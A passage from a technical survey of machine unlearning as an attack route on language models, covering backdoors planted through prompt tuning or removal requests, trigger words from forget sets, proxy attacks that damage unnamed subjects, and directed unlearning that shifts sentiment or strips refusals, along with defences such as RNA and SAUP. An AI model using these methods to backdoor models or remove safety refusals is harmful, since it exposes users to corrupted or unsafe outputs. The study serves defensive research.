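Some attacks with "unlearning" in their name involve no removal. *Forget the Unneeded* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one called BCU. It uses prompt tuning, a way to adapt a model that takes little compute because the developer trains only a small block of numbers added to each input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker takes such a block from a public repository, adds a backdoor and uploads it again as a useful tool for some task.

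The attacker has only 15 clean examples and a poisoned copy of each, with the trigger inserted and the label changed. With so little data, a model can easily link the attacker's label to ordinary words in the poisoned texts. BCU therefore adds an unlearning loss, which pushes the model's predictions on the poisoned texts away from what they were before the attack. Yang and colleagues say this makes the model forget the accidental links. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions on clean texts unchanged.

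The tests of BCU covered six classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and hate speech. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older language models, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of texts containing the trigger that the model gives the attacker's label, was between 99.1% and 100%. Accuracy on clean texts fell by no more than about 0.3 percentage points. For film reviews, GPT-J reached an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 95.17%, compared with 95.29% before the attack. On Llama 2, ASR was at least 99.1%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points.

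The unlearning loss mostly helps hide the backdoor by preserving the model's accuracy on clean text. On one language-understanding task, ordinary backdoor training of GPT-J gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 77.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.2 points. Adding the unlearning terms raised ASR to 88.8% and reduced the accuracy drop to 0.5 points. A separate part of the method, which increases the difference between the model's internal representations of clean and triggered texts, raised ASR to 99.8% without any unlearning.

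BCU therefore isn't evidence about removal requests, because the attacker teaches the model the trigger and its label directly and nobody asks a provider to forget anything. A requester couldn't carry out this attack, since it requires choosing the training objective and publishing the resulting model.

### When honest unlearning creates triggers

Unlearning can also create something like a trigger unintentionally. Huu-Tien and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor attack and argue that words from the forget set become the triggers. With RMU, for example, the forget set acts as the poisoned data and the scrambled representation as the attacker's target. When one of those words appears in an unrelated question, it can disrupt how the model processes the whole question.

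According to the paper, the model becomes unreliable when its input contains certain words, and may give a wrong answer or nonsense, but it learns no new malicious ability.

Their mathematical argument treats the effect of such a word as random noise. Let $z$ be the model's internal representation of a harmless question and $\epsilon$ the small disturbance that the word adds, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\eta$ in each direction. If $f$ turns the representation into an output, then

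$$f(z+\epsilon)-f(z)\;\approx\;J^{\top}\epsilon\;\sim\;\mathcal{N}\big(0,\;\eta\,J^{\top}J\big)$$

where $J$ contains the slopes of the output with respect to the representation. The output becomes more random if the word causes a larger disturbance or if the model is more sensitive at that point. Raising RMU's scaling constant enlarges the disturbance, so it should make the model more fragile, and experiments confirmed this.

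Huu-Tien and colleagues measured the problem in models that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous knowledge. They replaced one wrong option in questions from the MMLU exam with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, which is common in the forget set. This should not make the questions harder, and the original Zephyr model scored 59.8% on the altered questions, slightly above its usual 58.4%. After RMU, the model scored 56.8% on the normal questions and 47.3% on the altered ones. After one preference-based method, it scored 53.5% on the normal questions and 24.9% on the altered ones, which is no better than guessing.

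Accuracy on the altered questions was lower than the original model's by an average of 23% in relative terms across the three RMU-style methods tested, and by 43% across six preference-based methods. The main test uses a single conspicuous term, so the averages don't show how often an ordinary user would run into the problem.

The proposed repair, random noise augmentation (RNA), adds a little noise to the model's representations of retain-set text during unlearning, so that the model learns to tolerate small disturbances. It recovered an average of 66% of the lost accuracy for the RMU-style methods and 52% for the preference-based ones. Recovery ranged from 18.5% for one version of NPO to 91.4% for another preference-based method. Accuracy on normal questions and on forgotten subjects changed little.

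RNA comes with a theoretical guarantee, but it's weaker than the word suggests. If $\nu$ is the variance of the added noise and $r$ is how many times steeper the loss becomes when the forget-set word is present, the probability that RNA completely cancels the word's effect is approximately

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{\eta/\nu}}{1+r}\right)$$

When the noise is as large as the disturbance ($\eta=\nu$) and the word doesn't change the steepness ($r=1$), this is about 35%. Quadrupling $\nu$ raises it to about 42%, and no amount of noise can raise it above 50%. In practice, too much noise made the models worse. The experiments are therefore a better reason to use RNA than the theorem.

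The repair also has a drawback. Models with RNA relearned the hazardous material faster when someone retrained them on a few examples of it. Huu-Tien and colleagues acknowledge that RNA, like the methods it repairs, doesn't truly erase the knowledge.

### Can a requester plant the trigger alone?

A requester can exploit this weakness by choosing which words the forget set contains. Gradient ascent (GA) on a text makes each token less likely given all the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens include ordinary words as well as the names and facts that the provider wants to remove, so Ren and colleagues' attack can turn everyday words into a trigger. In the main tests, the requester reworded about a third of the forget-set questions, and the inserted words made up about 2% of the tokens.

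In addition to their tests on invented authors, Ren and colleagues had models forget real celebrities, using a general text about each person. This is closer to a real removal request because the models already knew about these people without extra training. When questions about a different celebrity contained the chosen word, recall was 15% to 51% lower after the malicious request than after honest unlearning.

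The attack wasn't reliable, however. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned 5% of the data about invented authors, its recall on questions containing the chosen words averaged 0.24 after the attack, compared with 0.66 after honest unlearning. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.27, so the model must have kept most of its recall in at least one run.

This is a backdoor by the definition used here, because the requester picks the trigger, the trigger works on questions the requester has never seen, and the model behaves almost normally without it. But the requester can only make the model answer badly when the trigger appears, not choose what it writes. Unlike most backdoor attackers, who keep the trigger secret for later use, the requester picks a common word so that ordinary users will set it off by accident.

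Chen and colleagues' requester has the opposite combination of abilities, with a choice of wrong answer but no trigger.

| Study | Who the attacker is | Does a trigger work on new inputs? | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | Supplier | Yes | Gives the answers it was supposed to forget |
| Yang and colleagues | Supplier of a tuned add-on | Yes | Gives the label the attacker chose |
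| Ren and colleagues | Requester | Yes | Fails to answer, or answers wrongly |
| Chen and colleagues | Requester | No trigger | Gives chosen wrong answers to 20 selected inputs |

As of December 2026, no published study appears to show an outside requester, acting alone, planting a trigger that makes a generative language model produce output of the requester's choice. Li, Zhu and colleagues' review of backdoors created or activated through unlearning lists only one attack on a language model, by Shang and colleagues. The review omits Ren and colleagues' attack, so a study's absence from published reviews doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. Attacks on image classifiers such as Zhao and colleagues' don't show that an unlearning request alone is enough, because the attacker also has to plant data before the model is trained.

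This is likely to be hard because a requester controls only the forget set, which doesn't specify a replacement answer. The supplier in Shang and colleagues' study can train the model on the exact answers it should give when the trigger appears. Gradient alignment might get around this limit, but the update would have to work for a range of prompts instead of 20 known ones, without changing the answers to those prompts when the trigger was missing.

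Planting a hidden trigger would probably be easiest in a language model that only picks between two labels, such as "positive" and "negative". Ren and colleagues have shown that a requester can tie the effect of forgetting to a chosen word, and with two labels that effect could flip the answer. This is an inference from the mechanism, and nobody seems to have tested it.

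## Can a request distort answers on subjects it never names?

A removal request can damage a model's answers about a subject the request never mentions, and the requester can choose that subject in advance. Li, Zhu and colleagues call this the proxy unlearning attack. The requester submits only names that the provider allows people to remove, and the provider unlearns them as requested. Nobody seems to have shown that a requester can also choose what the model says about the damaged subject.

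This section distinguishes damage, random drift and chosen bias. Damage means the model replaces an answer it used to give with something wrong or meaningless. Random drift means its answers shift in a direction nobody chose, which another random seed might have reversed. Chosen bias means its answers shift in the direction the attacker wanted. Showing chosen bias requires a control, because unlearning with random settings can also shift a model's answers.

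### How an update spreads between subjects

A model represents each subject as a pattern of activations, or a direction in a space with a few thousand dimensions. It represents far more subjects than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular and some partly overlap, which is called superposition. An update that changes how the model processes one direction also affects any subject whose direction overlaps with it.

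Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, calculated this effect for knowledge editing, a technique that changes a single fact by adjusting a model's weights. They treat part of one layer as a store that returns a value for each key. The key is the activation pattern for a subject, and the value carries what the layer knows about it. If an edit changes the value for key $k_e$ by $\delta$, the value for another key $k_j$ changes by

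$$\Delta v_j=p(k_e,k_j)\,\delta\qquad\text{with}\qquad p(k_e,k_j)=\frac{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_e}$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the keys. When $p$ is 0, the edit leaves the other subject alone. When $p$ is 1, the other subject changes exactly as much as the edited one.

Hu and colleagues measured $p$ between 128 subjects in each of 11 models, the largest with 13 billion weights. Most pairs scored close to zero, but a few overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of four models, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky scored above 0.95, so an edit there that changed one man's native language to French would also change the other's. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also scored very high, although different companies make them.

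Overlap was weaker in larger models from the same family. The proxy attack might therefore work less well on the leading commercial models, but no experiment has tested this. The formula is also only a rough guide to unlearning, which changes the weights through many gradient steps instead of one calculated edit.

### Finding names that overlap with a target

To measure the overlap between two entities, Li, Zhu and colleagues put each name into the same set of prompts. They record the activations at the name in every layer and average them over the prompts. They then compare the two averages using cosine similarity, but only after a correction called whitening:

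$$\rho_l(a,b)=\cos\!\left(C_l^{-1/2}h_{a,l},\;C_l^{-1/2}h_{b,l}\right)$$

Here $h_{a,l}$ is the average activation for entity $a$ at layer $l$, and $C_l$ is the covariance matrix for all the entities at that layer.

Whitening is necessary because a model's activations all point in roughly the same direction, which makes almost any two entities look alike. Suppose each activation pattern had two numbers, and the first was typically ten times as large as the second. The patterns (10, 1) and (10, -1) would have a plain cosine similarity of 0.98, mostly because nearly every entity has the same large first number. Whitening rescales the two numbers to similar sizes, giving (1, 1) and (1, -1), and the similarity drops to zero.

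Li, Zhu and colleagues count two entities as overlapping if their whitened similarity is at least 0.9 in one or more layers. Their attacker searches up to 100,000 removable names from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, for those that overlap with the target. The attacker ignores names that overlap with almost everything, since removing those would damage the model too broadly.

A provider would struggle to recognise the resulting request. Across about 10,000 overlapping pairs, the two names shared few letter sequences (an average score of 0.07 out of 1) but were moderately similar in meaning (0.66). Related meanings may therefore explain part of the damage. Testing requests made up of names with similar meanings but little overlap would help separate the effect of meaning from that of overlap.

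The overlap also depends on the prompt. For 30 pairs in the Llama model, whitened similarity averaged 0.9996 when the model processed the names alone, but 0.26 when the names were inside questions. That was still about twice the same entities' similarity to unrelated ones, but much weaker than one would expect from the 0.9 threshold.

### How much damage the request does

Li, Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with targets from three datasets covering general facts, medical terms and social groups. For each entity, they asked the model what it is, what category it belongs to and what people associate with it. A larger model marked each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is the average mark. The table gives the scores before and after unlearning with gradient ascent, when the attacker had access to the model's internals.

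| Model | Targets from | Target entities | Requested names | Unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | General facts | 0.84 → 0.50 | 0.83 → 0.38 | 0.76 → 0.59 |
| Llama | Medical terms | 0.83 → 0.51 | 0.81 → 0.52 | 0.74 → 0.67 |
| Llama | Social groups | 0.85 → 0.28 | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.65 |
| Qwen | General facts | 0.84 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.67 | 0.73 → 0.65 |
| Qwen | Medical terms | 0.93 → 0.68 | 0.83 → 0.72 | 0.74 → 0.69 |
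| Qwen | Social groups | 0.90 → 0.62 | 0.82 → 0.64 | 0.73 → 0.68 |

In four of the six rows, the targets lost more than the requested names did. This may be because several requested names can overlap with the same target, and their effects add up. On Llama, the average loss for targets from the social groups dataset rose from 0.12 with one name per target to 0.42 with sixteen.

The damage fell mainly on the targets but also affected other entities. For general facts on Llama, the damage to unrelated entities was half as large as for the targets, and a provider might notice it.

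Requests of the same size with random names did much less harm. Averaged over both models, all three datasets and two unlearning methods, the targets lost 0.33 after the chosen requests and 0.05 after the random ones. This is the best evidence that the choice of names matters. However, Li, Zhu and colleagues matched the requests by size, not by how thoroughly the model forgot the names. The chosen names had similar representations, so they may have reinforced one another during unlearning, which would have made the whole update stronger.

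An attacker who couldn't see inside Qwen 2.5 7B could choose names using another model from the same family. The table shows the average losses over the three datasets and two unlearning methods.

| How the attacker chose the names | Loss on targets | Loss on unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Using the target model itself | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Using Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Using Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.12 | 0.05 |
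| At random | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The 14-billion-weight substitute worked almost as well as direct access. The smallest substitute was much less useful, though still better than guessing. As with Chen and colleagues' transfer test, the results apply best to a provider whose choice of base model is public or easy to guess.

Gentler unlearning would protect the target but also leave the requested names in the model. In one test on Llama with gradient ascent, a single pass through the forget set lowered the target score by 0.07 and the requested names' score by 0.03. After eight passes, the drops were 0.86 and 0.80. In Ren and colleagues' attack with everyday words, the intended forgetting and the unwanted damage also appeared together, between steps 10 and 20 of the update.

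### Lost knowledge or a consistent bias?

The wrong answers look like damage. After the attack, the model described death as a video game, Australia as a film and "child" as a web framework. It answered a question about the Hualapai people, a Native American tribe, with only punctuation, and it answered questions about Germany by repeating the word "known". Many of the wrong answers involve games, films or software, which might be a form of drift, but there are too few examples to establish a pattern.

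Li, Zhu and colleagues warn that the attack could lead to social bias, such as offensive descriptions of a demographic group. Their main score measures whether an answer is correct, so it can't distinguish a prejudiced answer from a nonsensical one. When asked what "women" refers to, the damaged model described a film, which is a serious failure but doesn't express a view of women.

Damage that erases a fact could make a model easier to mislead. In a single example from one run, the original model refused to describe Nintendo as a medical technology provider, but the damaged model agreed and cited one of the company's game accessories as support.

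Unlearning also causes unintended damage. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated questions about material close to the forgotten content and about more distant subjects. Unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to as many as 98.7% of the questions, which the original model could answer. The researchers designed the questions to find failures, so an ordinary user would probably see far fewer. In the proxy attack, by contrast, the requester chooses which subject is damaged.

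### Repairing the target without restoring the request

Li, Zhu and colleagues also propose a defence, superposition-aware unlearning protection (SAUP). The provider keeps a list of entities to protect and measures their overlap with the names in each request. The provider then unlearns the request as usual and trains the model again to repair the protected entities that were at risk. The repair minimises

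$$a_1\,\ell_{\text{protected}}+a_2\,\ell_{\text{unrelated}}-a_3\,\ell_{\text{requested}}+a_4\,\ell_{\text{overlap}}$$

The constants $a_1$ to $a_4$ weight the terms. The first two terms are ordinary training losses on the entities at risk and on unrelated entities. The third has a minus sign, so it continues gradient ascent on the requested names. The last term penalises overlap between each protected entity and the requested names that put it at risk, and moves only the requested names' representations.

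Repairing a protected entity can also bring back the requested names, because the two share representations. SAUP therefore removes part of the repair gradient. If $g_V$ is the gradient of the loss on the protected entity and $g_U$ the gradient on the requested name, SAUP replaces $g_V$ with

$$g_V-\max\!\left(0,\frac{g_V\cdot g_U}{\|g_U\|^2}\right)g_U$$

For example, if $g_V=(3,1)$ and $g_U=(1,0)$, the result is $(0,1)$. The repair still makes progress on the protected entity, but to first order it no longer helps the model relearn the requested name. When the two gradients point in opposing directions, SAUP leaves $g_V$ unchanged.

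SAUP restored about 85% of the targets' lost score on Llama and 66% on Qwen, averaged over the three datasets and two unlearning methods. On Llama, it also reversed about two fifths of the requested forgetting, which someone with a legal right to removal might reasonably object to. In the worst case, unlearning had cut the score for the requested names from 0.83 to 0.29, and SAUP raised it to 0.59.

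In the Qwen results, the repair brought back very little of the material targeted for unlearning, but unlearning hadn't removed much of it. The average score for the targeted names was 0.82 before unlearning, 0.66 afterwards and 0.67 after the repair.

A simpler defence is to question the model about the protected entities after unlearning and repair any whose answers have got worse. In tests on Llama, this sometimes restored the targets more fully than SAUP did, but it also brought back more of the names the model had been asked to forget. It missed some of the entities that SAUP had marked as at risk, including 18% of those from the general facts dataset. But being marked by SAUP doesn't prove damage, so some of the missed entities may have been fine.

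SAUP protects only what is on the provider's list. In the experiments, the list contained the whole dataset the targets came from. A provider with millions of users couldn't list every company, illness or community an attacker might target. The provider's usual verification wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it covers only the entities named in the request.

### Choosing the direction of unlearning

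In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give much stronger evidence that unlearning can produce a chosen bias. They replaced the random direction usually used in representation misdirection with one that represented a particular concept, such as positive sentiment.

To find this direction, they gave the model two sets of prompts that differed in the concept, such as positive and negative film reviews. They trained a simple classifier to tell the resulting activations apart, and its weights supplied the direction $w$. Their main method adds this direction to the original activations for the forget set:

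$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big\|M_\theta(x)-\big(M_{\text{ref}}(x)+c\,w\big)\big\|_2^2$$

The symbols are the same as for RMU, and $c$ sets the strength of the push. A second version removes the concept by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along $w$. Both versions keep RMU's retain term.

The forget set in the main experiments covered hazardous biology and computer security, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. The models' behaviour still changed on film reviews and other unrelated tasks. The table compares the chosen direction with a random one.

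| Measure | Model | Before | Random direction | Chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews labelled positive | Zephyr-7B | 13.3% | 16.8% | 44.9% |
| Negative reviews labelled positive | Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 5.6% | 32.5% |
| Truthful answers, truth added | Zephyr-7B | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| Truthful answers, truth removed | Zephyr-7B | 39.0% | 38.6% | 26.1% |
| Harmless requests refused, refusal added | Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
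| Harmful requests refused, refusal removed | Llama 3 8B | 98.1% | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| Stereotyped option chosen | Mistral-7B | 60.8% | 46.8% | 36.6% |

The sentiment and refusal results are clear examples of a chosen bias. The changes are large and match what was intended, and random directions don't reproduce them. Dang and colleagues also pushed sentiment the other way and made a model write more often in French, Spanish, Japanese or Vietnamese. The effect on truthfulness is smaller but still well above that of a random direction.

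The stereotype result is partly random drift, which could have looked like successful steering without a random control. On Mistral, the chosen direction reduced stereotyped choices by 24 points, but a random direction reduced them by 14. A similar problem appeared when the forget set was the Harry Potter novels, where the truth direction raised one measure of word overlap with truthful answers by 11.0 points and a random direction raised it by 10.3.

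Unlearning with a random direction can also make a model fail to give a valid answer. In one test on positive reviews, Mistral always answered "positive" or "negative" before unlearning, but gave neither label 93% of the time afterward.

General benchmarks would reveal little about the sentiment bias. Zephyr scored 54.8% on MMLU after unlearning with the positive direction and 55.8% with a random one, compared with 58.4% before. Removing refusals from Llama was easier to notice, because its score dropped from 63.8% to 55.1%.

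### Who controls the direction?

These results describe what a supplier could do, because whoever runs the unlearning sets the direction in which activations are pushed. A supplier could advertise a model with its hazardous knowledge removed and secretly make its judgements more favourable. An outside requester chooses the text but not the direction in which the provider pushes its activations.

A provider who picks a random direction is unlikely to hit a harmful concept by accident. Dang and colleagues prove that if $u$ is a direction drawn evenly from all those in a space of $d$ dimensions, then

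$$\Pr\big(|u\cdot w|>\epsilon\big)\;\le\;2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that the cosine similarity is above 0.1 or below -0.1 is less than one in 100 million. The guarantee doesn't quite cover the original RMU method, which draws every entry of the vector between 0 and 1. Two directions drawn that way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so an outsider could roughly predict the direction a provider will use. That would help an attacker only if that direction corresponded to something useful, and there is no evidence that it does.

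The original RMU method also seems harder to steer. When Dang and colleagues gave it the truth direction, truthful answers rose by only 0.5 points on Zephyr and 3.0 on Mistral. Their own version raised them by 5.9 points on both models. They leave open whether gradient ascent and negative preference optimization can produce similar side effects. All their models had seven or eight billion weights.

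### When forgotten refusals spread

A narrow request can also change the same behaviour across many subjects. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) wanted models to stop refusing requests in one domain but keep refusing elsewhere. They collected about 600 to 700 prompts that a model had refused or that belonged to the chosen domain, and used negative preference optimization to make the model forget its refusals. They then measured how often it refused prompts in seven domains, five of which are shown in the table.

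| Prompts about | Mistral, before | Security refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned | Qwen, before | Security refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 67% | 6% | 10% | 93% | 10% | 13% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% | 98% | 91% | 18% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 94.5% | 62% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
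| Medical and legal advice | 46% | 40% | 17% | 42% | 42% | 33% |

Mushtaq and colleagues found that unlearning security refusals had a fairly narrow effect, especially on Qwen, but the effect of unlearning safety refusals spread much further. After unlearning safety refusals, Mistral refused only 10% of computer security prompts, a lower rate than in the targeted safety domain. Its MMLU score dropped by only about one point.

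The bias row records how often the model refused questions about religion from a test of social bias, not how often its answers were prejudiced. A model that stops refusing such questions might still answer all of them fairly. The study therefore shows that a tendency to comply can spread, but it does not show that the model's opinions changed.

The change the researchers requested in one domain carried over to others, where they wanted refusals to stay the same. This spread isn't random drift, because refusal rates fell in almost every domain and never rose by more than a point.

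Shared representations are a plausible cause of the spread in refusals. In an early layer of Mistral, the direction for computer security was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, while the direction for safety overlapped broadly with every other domain. The refusals spread in the same pattern. But Mushtaq and colleagues had only two unlearned domains to compare, so the match could be a coincidence, and they didn't test whether reducing the overlap would stop the spread.

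They also controlled the whole process and used the model's own refusals as the forget set. A provider would have little reason to accept a request to forget refusals, but Song and colleagues' attack suggests that a requester can weaken refusals in a less obvious way.

### Could a requester choose the bias too?

A requester who wanted to give a model a chosen bias about an unnamed subject would have to control both which subject changes and how the answers change. Li, Zhu and colleagues' attacker can choose the subject, but the resulting errors are scattered. The requester who flips sentiment on chosen inputs controls the answers, but only for 20 texts picked in advance. An attacker might combine the two approaches by using overlapping names to reach the subject and gradient alignment to favour one kind of answer, but this is speculation.

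As with hidden triggers, an attacker may find it easier to distort answers to questions with only two possible answers. If damage alone changed a model's usual "yes" to "no" when someone asked whether a company's products are safe, the change would look like a bias against the company. Li, Zhu and colleagues scored open-ended answers, so their results don't show whether this would work.

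## Does preference-based unlearning resist better than gradient ascent?

Preference-based unlearning probably doesn't resist malicious requests much better than gradient ascent (GA). Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits how far an update can move the model, but its first step is the same as GA's. In a direct comparison on one requester's attack, the two methods did about equally badly. Some preference-based methods also train the model on a replacement answer, which adds a risk because whoever writes that answer decides what the model learns.

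### How NPO slows down

The NPO loss for a single forget-set example depends only on $r$, the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning:

$$\ell=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\qquad\text{with}\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed, the gradient of $r$ is $r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The chain rule then gives

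$$\nabla\ell=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^{\beta-1}}{1+r^{\beta}}\cdot r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient of the GA loss is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ without the fraction. For any one example, NPO's gradient therefore points in the same direction as GA's, and the fraction scales its size.

| How likely the answer is now | Weight, $\beta=0.1$ | Weight, $\beta=0.5$ | Weight, $\beta=1$ |
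|---|---|---|---|
| As likely as before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times less likely | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 times less likely | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| 10 billion times less likely | 0.18 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 20-token answer becomes ten billion times less likely when each token becomes only about three times less likely. For a one-token label such as "positive", that single token would have to become ten billion times less likely. NPO therefore slows down much sooner on long answers than on short labels.

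Zhang and colleagues proved how much the weight matters over a long run for a simple two-class model with forget-set examples that barely overlap. The distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO. Once the run is long, ten times as many steps would take GA about ten times as far but add only a roughly constant amount to NPO's distance.

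### The slowdown can come too late

The example of the shop's review model, where a request turned an odd phrase into a trigger, shows why a limit on distance may not help. The table gives the same calculation with NPO added, using the same step size.

| Steps | P(positive) with the phrase, GA | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ | NPO, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
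| 10 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 20 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.06 |

The label flips on the tenth step in all three cases, when the answer's probability drops below 0.5. The answer is then still more than half as likely as it was at the start, and NPO's weight is about 0.97 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.72 for $\beta=1$. This is consistent with Chapagain and colleagues' film-review test, where NPO seems to have pushed a trigger's effect past neutral and into the opposite label.

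Negative preference optimization (NPO) could give more protection than gradient ascent when a model writes freely. The attacker's chosen sentence may start out extremely unlikely, so the update would have to raise its probability a great deal before the model produced it.

### Would a carefully chosen forget set still work?

Preference-based unlearning should in principle resist better than gradient ascent, although this is an inference from the mechanism. However, Chen and colleagues, who flipped answers on 20 chosen inputs, select their forget data using the model's gradients before unlearning. At that point, negative preference optimization (NPO) gives every example a weight of exactly 1, so the attack would select the same data and the first step would help the attacker just as much as under gradient ascent.

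The two methods diverge later because each example gets its own weight. If $g_i$ is the loss gradient for example $i$, $W_i$ its NPO weight and $g_t$ the gradient of the attacker's target loss, an NPO step of size $\eta$ changes the target loss by approximately

$$\eta\sum_i W_i\,g_i\cdot g_t$$

The attacker wants this sum to be negative. Suppose a request contains two examples whose inner products with $g_t$ are -3 and -1. At the start, the sum is -4 under either method. If the model forgets the first example quickly, so that its weight drops to 0.2 while the other's is still 0.9, the sum shrinks to -1.5. The attack is then less than half as strong, but it still pushes the model in the direction the attacker wants.

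Because the weights are always positive, the sum can't change sign as long as each example helps the attacker on its own. A request that relies on examples cancelling each other's side effects would be more fragile. Chen and colleagues' simplified selection procedure scores each training example by its own inner product, so it favours requests whose examples each help the attacker. This reasoning assumes that the gradients keep roughly their original directions, which becomes less likely as unlearning continues.

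Chen and colleagues say that their attack transfers between unlearning methods because the methods share objectives. They tested it on GA, two versions of GA with a retain term, and representation misdirection (RMU), but not on NPO.

### A direct comparison

Li and colleagues ran their proxy attack, which damages a model's knowledge of a subject not named in the request, against both GA and NPO. The table shows the average drop in the model's knowledge score (0 to 1) across two models and three datasets.

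| Entities | GA | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the request never named | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Requested names | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Unrelated entities | 0.09 | 0.08 |

NPO harmed the targets more than GA did in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. The biggest difference was for medical terms on Qwen, where the targets lost 0.36 with NPO and 0.24 with GA. NPO also removed more of the requested names, so the stronger forgetting may explain the extra damage. When the attacker chose the names using a larger Qwen model as a substitute, the average loss on targets was 0.22 for both methods.

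NPO had a small advantage when unlearning ran longer. In a separate test on Llama, eight passes through the forget set lowered the target score by 0.78 with NPO and 0.86 with GA. Unrelated entities lost less than 0.10 with NPO and up to 0.135 with GA. The smaller loss on unrelated entities is better for users, but it could also make the attack harder to notice, since the targets still lost most of their score.

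This attack selects names whose representations overlap and aims only to damage what the model knows. It is good evidence that NPO doesn't confine damage to one subject, but weak evidence about whether an attacker could use NPO to make the model give a chosen answer.

### What the gradients show

Wang and colleagues' G-effect study, which estimates how much an unlearning update harms performance on a given set of data, found smaller effects for NPO than for GA. NPO's effects also faded sooner, as its average weight fell rapidly from 1 towards 0. With $\beta$ at 1 or 2, NPO did more to remove the forget set than to harm other data, but at smaller values it behaved more like GA.

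The weights also tended to be larger for examples that the model could forget with little harm to other data. This helps an honest provider, but it may not hinder a careful attacker, who also wants to avoid that harm. The weight depends only on how far the model has forgotten an answer, not on what else the update changes. In some cases, examples that did a lot of damage elsewhere received larger weights.

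The study also measured how much of the original text each model still held after unlearning 5% of TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. These are the results for Llama 2, with a retain term added to every method.

| Model | Forget set | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| GA | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Training on replacement answers only | 0.84 | 0.56 |

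NPO did less damage than GA but still erased most of what the model knew about the other authors. The model scored 0.53 for general ability and real-world knowledge after NPO, compared with 0.63 before unlearning and zero after GA. A provider would immediately reject the GA model, along with any attack it contained, but might accept the NPO model.

GA's instability could also make an attack harder to plan. On the smallest TOFU task, Zhang and colleagues found that GA's forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed, while NPO's plateaued. GA's best stopping point also varied unpredictably between tasks. A requester who doesn't know how long the provider will run the unlearning might therefore find NPO's result easier to predict.

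### What does a model move towards when told only what to avoid?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, looked for a hidden destination in this kind of training. They took the finished model's answers to held-out questions and called them endpoints. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated

$$\delta=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}$$

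where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the loss on the endpoint answers and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training objective. A positive $\delta$ means that the next step makes the endpoint answers more likely. This is the inner product used in gradient alignment, with the model's own final answers in place of the attacker's.

They ran NPO on 5% of TOFU for 70 steps, using Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters, and measured the score every ten steps. The average score was positive at every checkpoint, so the model moved steadily towards answers that nobody had specified. Some agreement is expected because the steps themselves determine where a run ends. But if the updates had kept changing direction, some checkpoints should have scored below zero.

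A steady direction would help an attacker who could choose it, because successive steps would add up instead of cancelling out. The study doesn't test whether an attacker can choose the direction through the forget set. Zhang and colleagues' examples give some idea of what the model does without such steering. After NPO with a retain term, it answered questions about forgotten authors fluently and in the usual pattern, but with the wrong facts.

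### Replacement answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from which Zhang and colleagues derived NPO, uses a preferred answer as well as a rejected one. In unlearning, the rejected answer comes from the forget set and the preferred answer is its replacement, often "I don't know". If $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the current probabilities of the two answers, each divided by its original value, the loss for one example is

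$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

and each training step moves the weights in the direction

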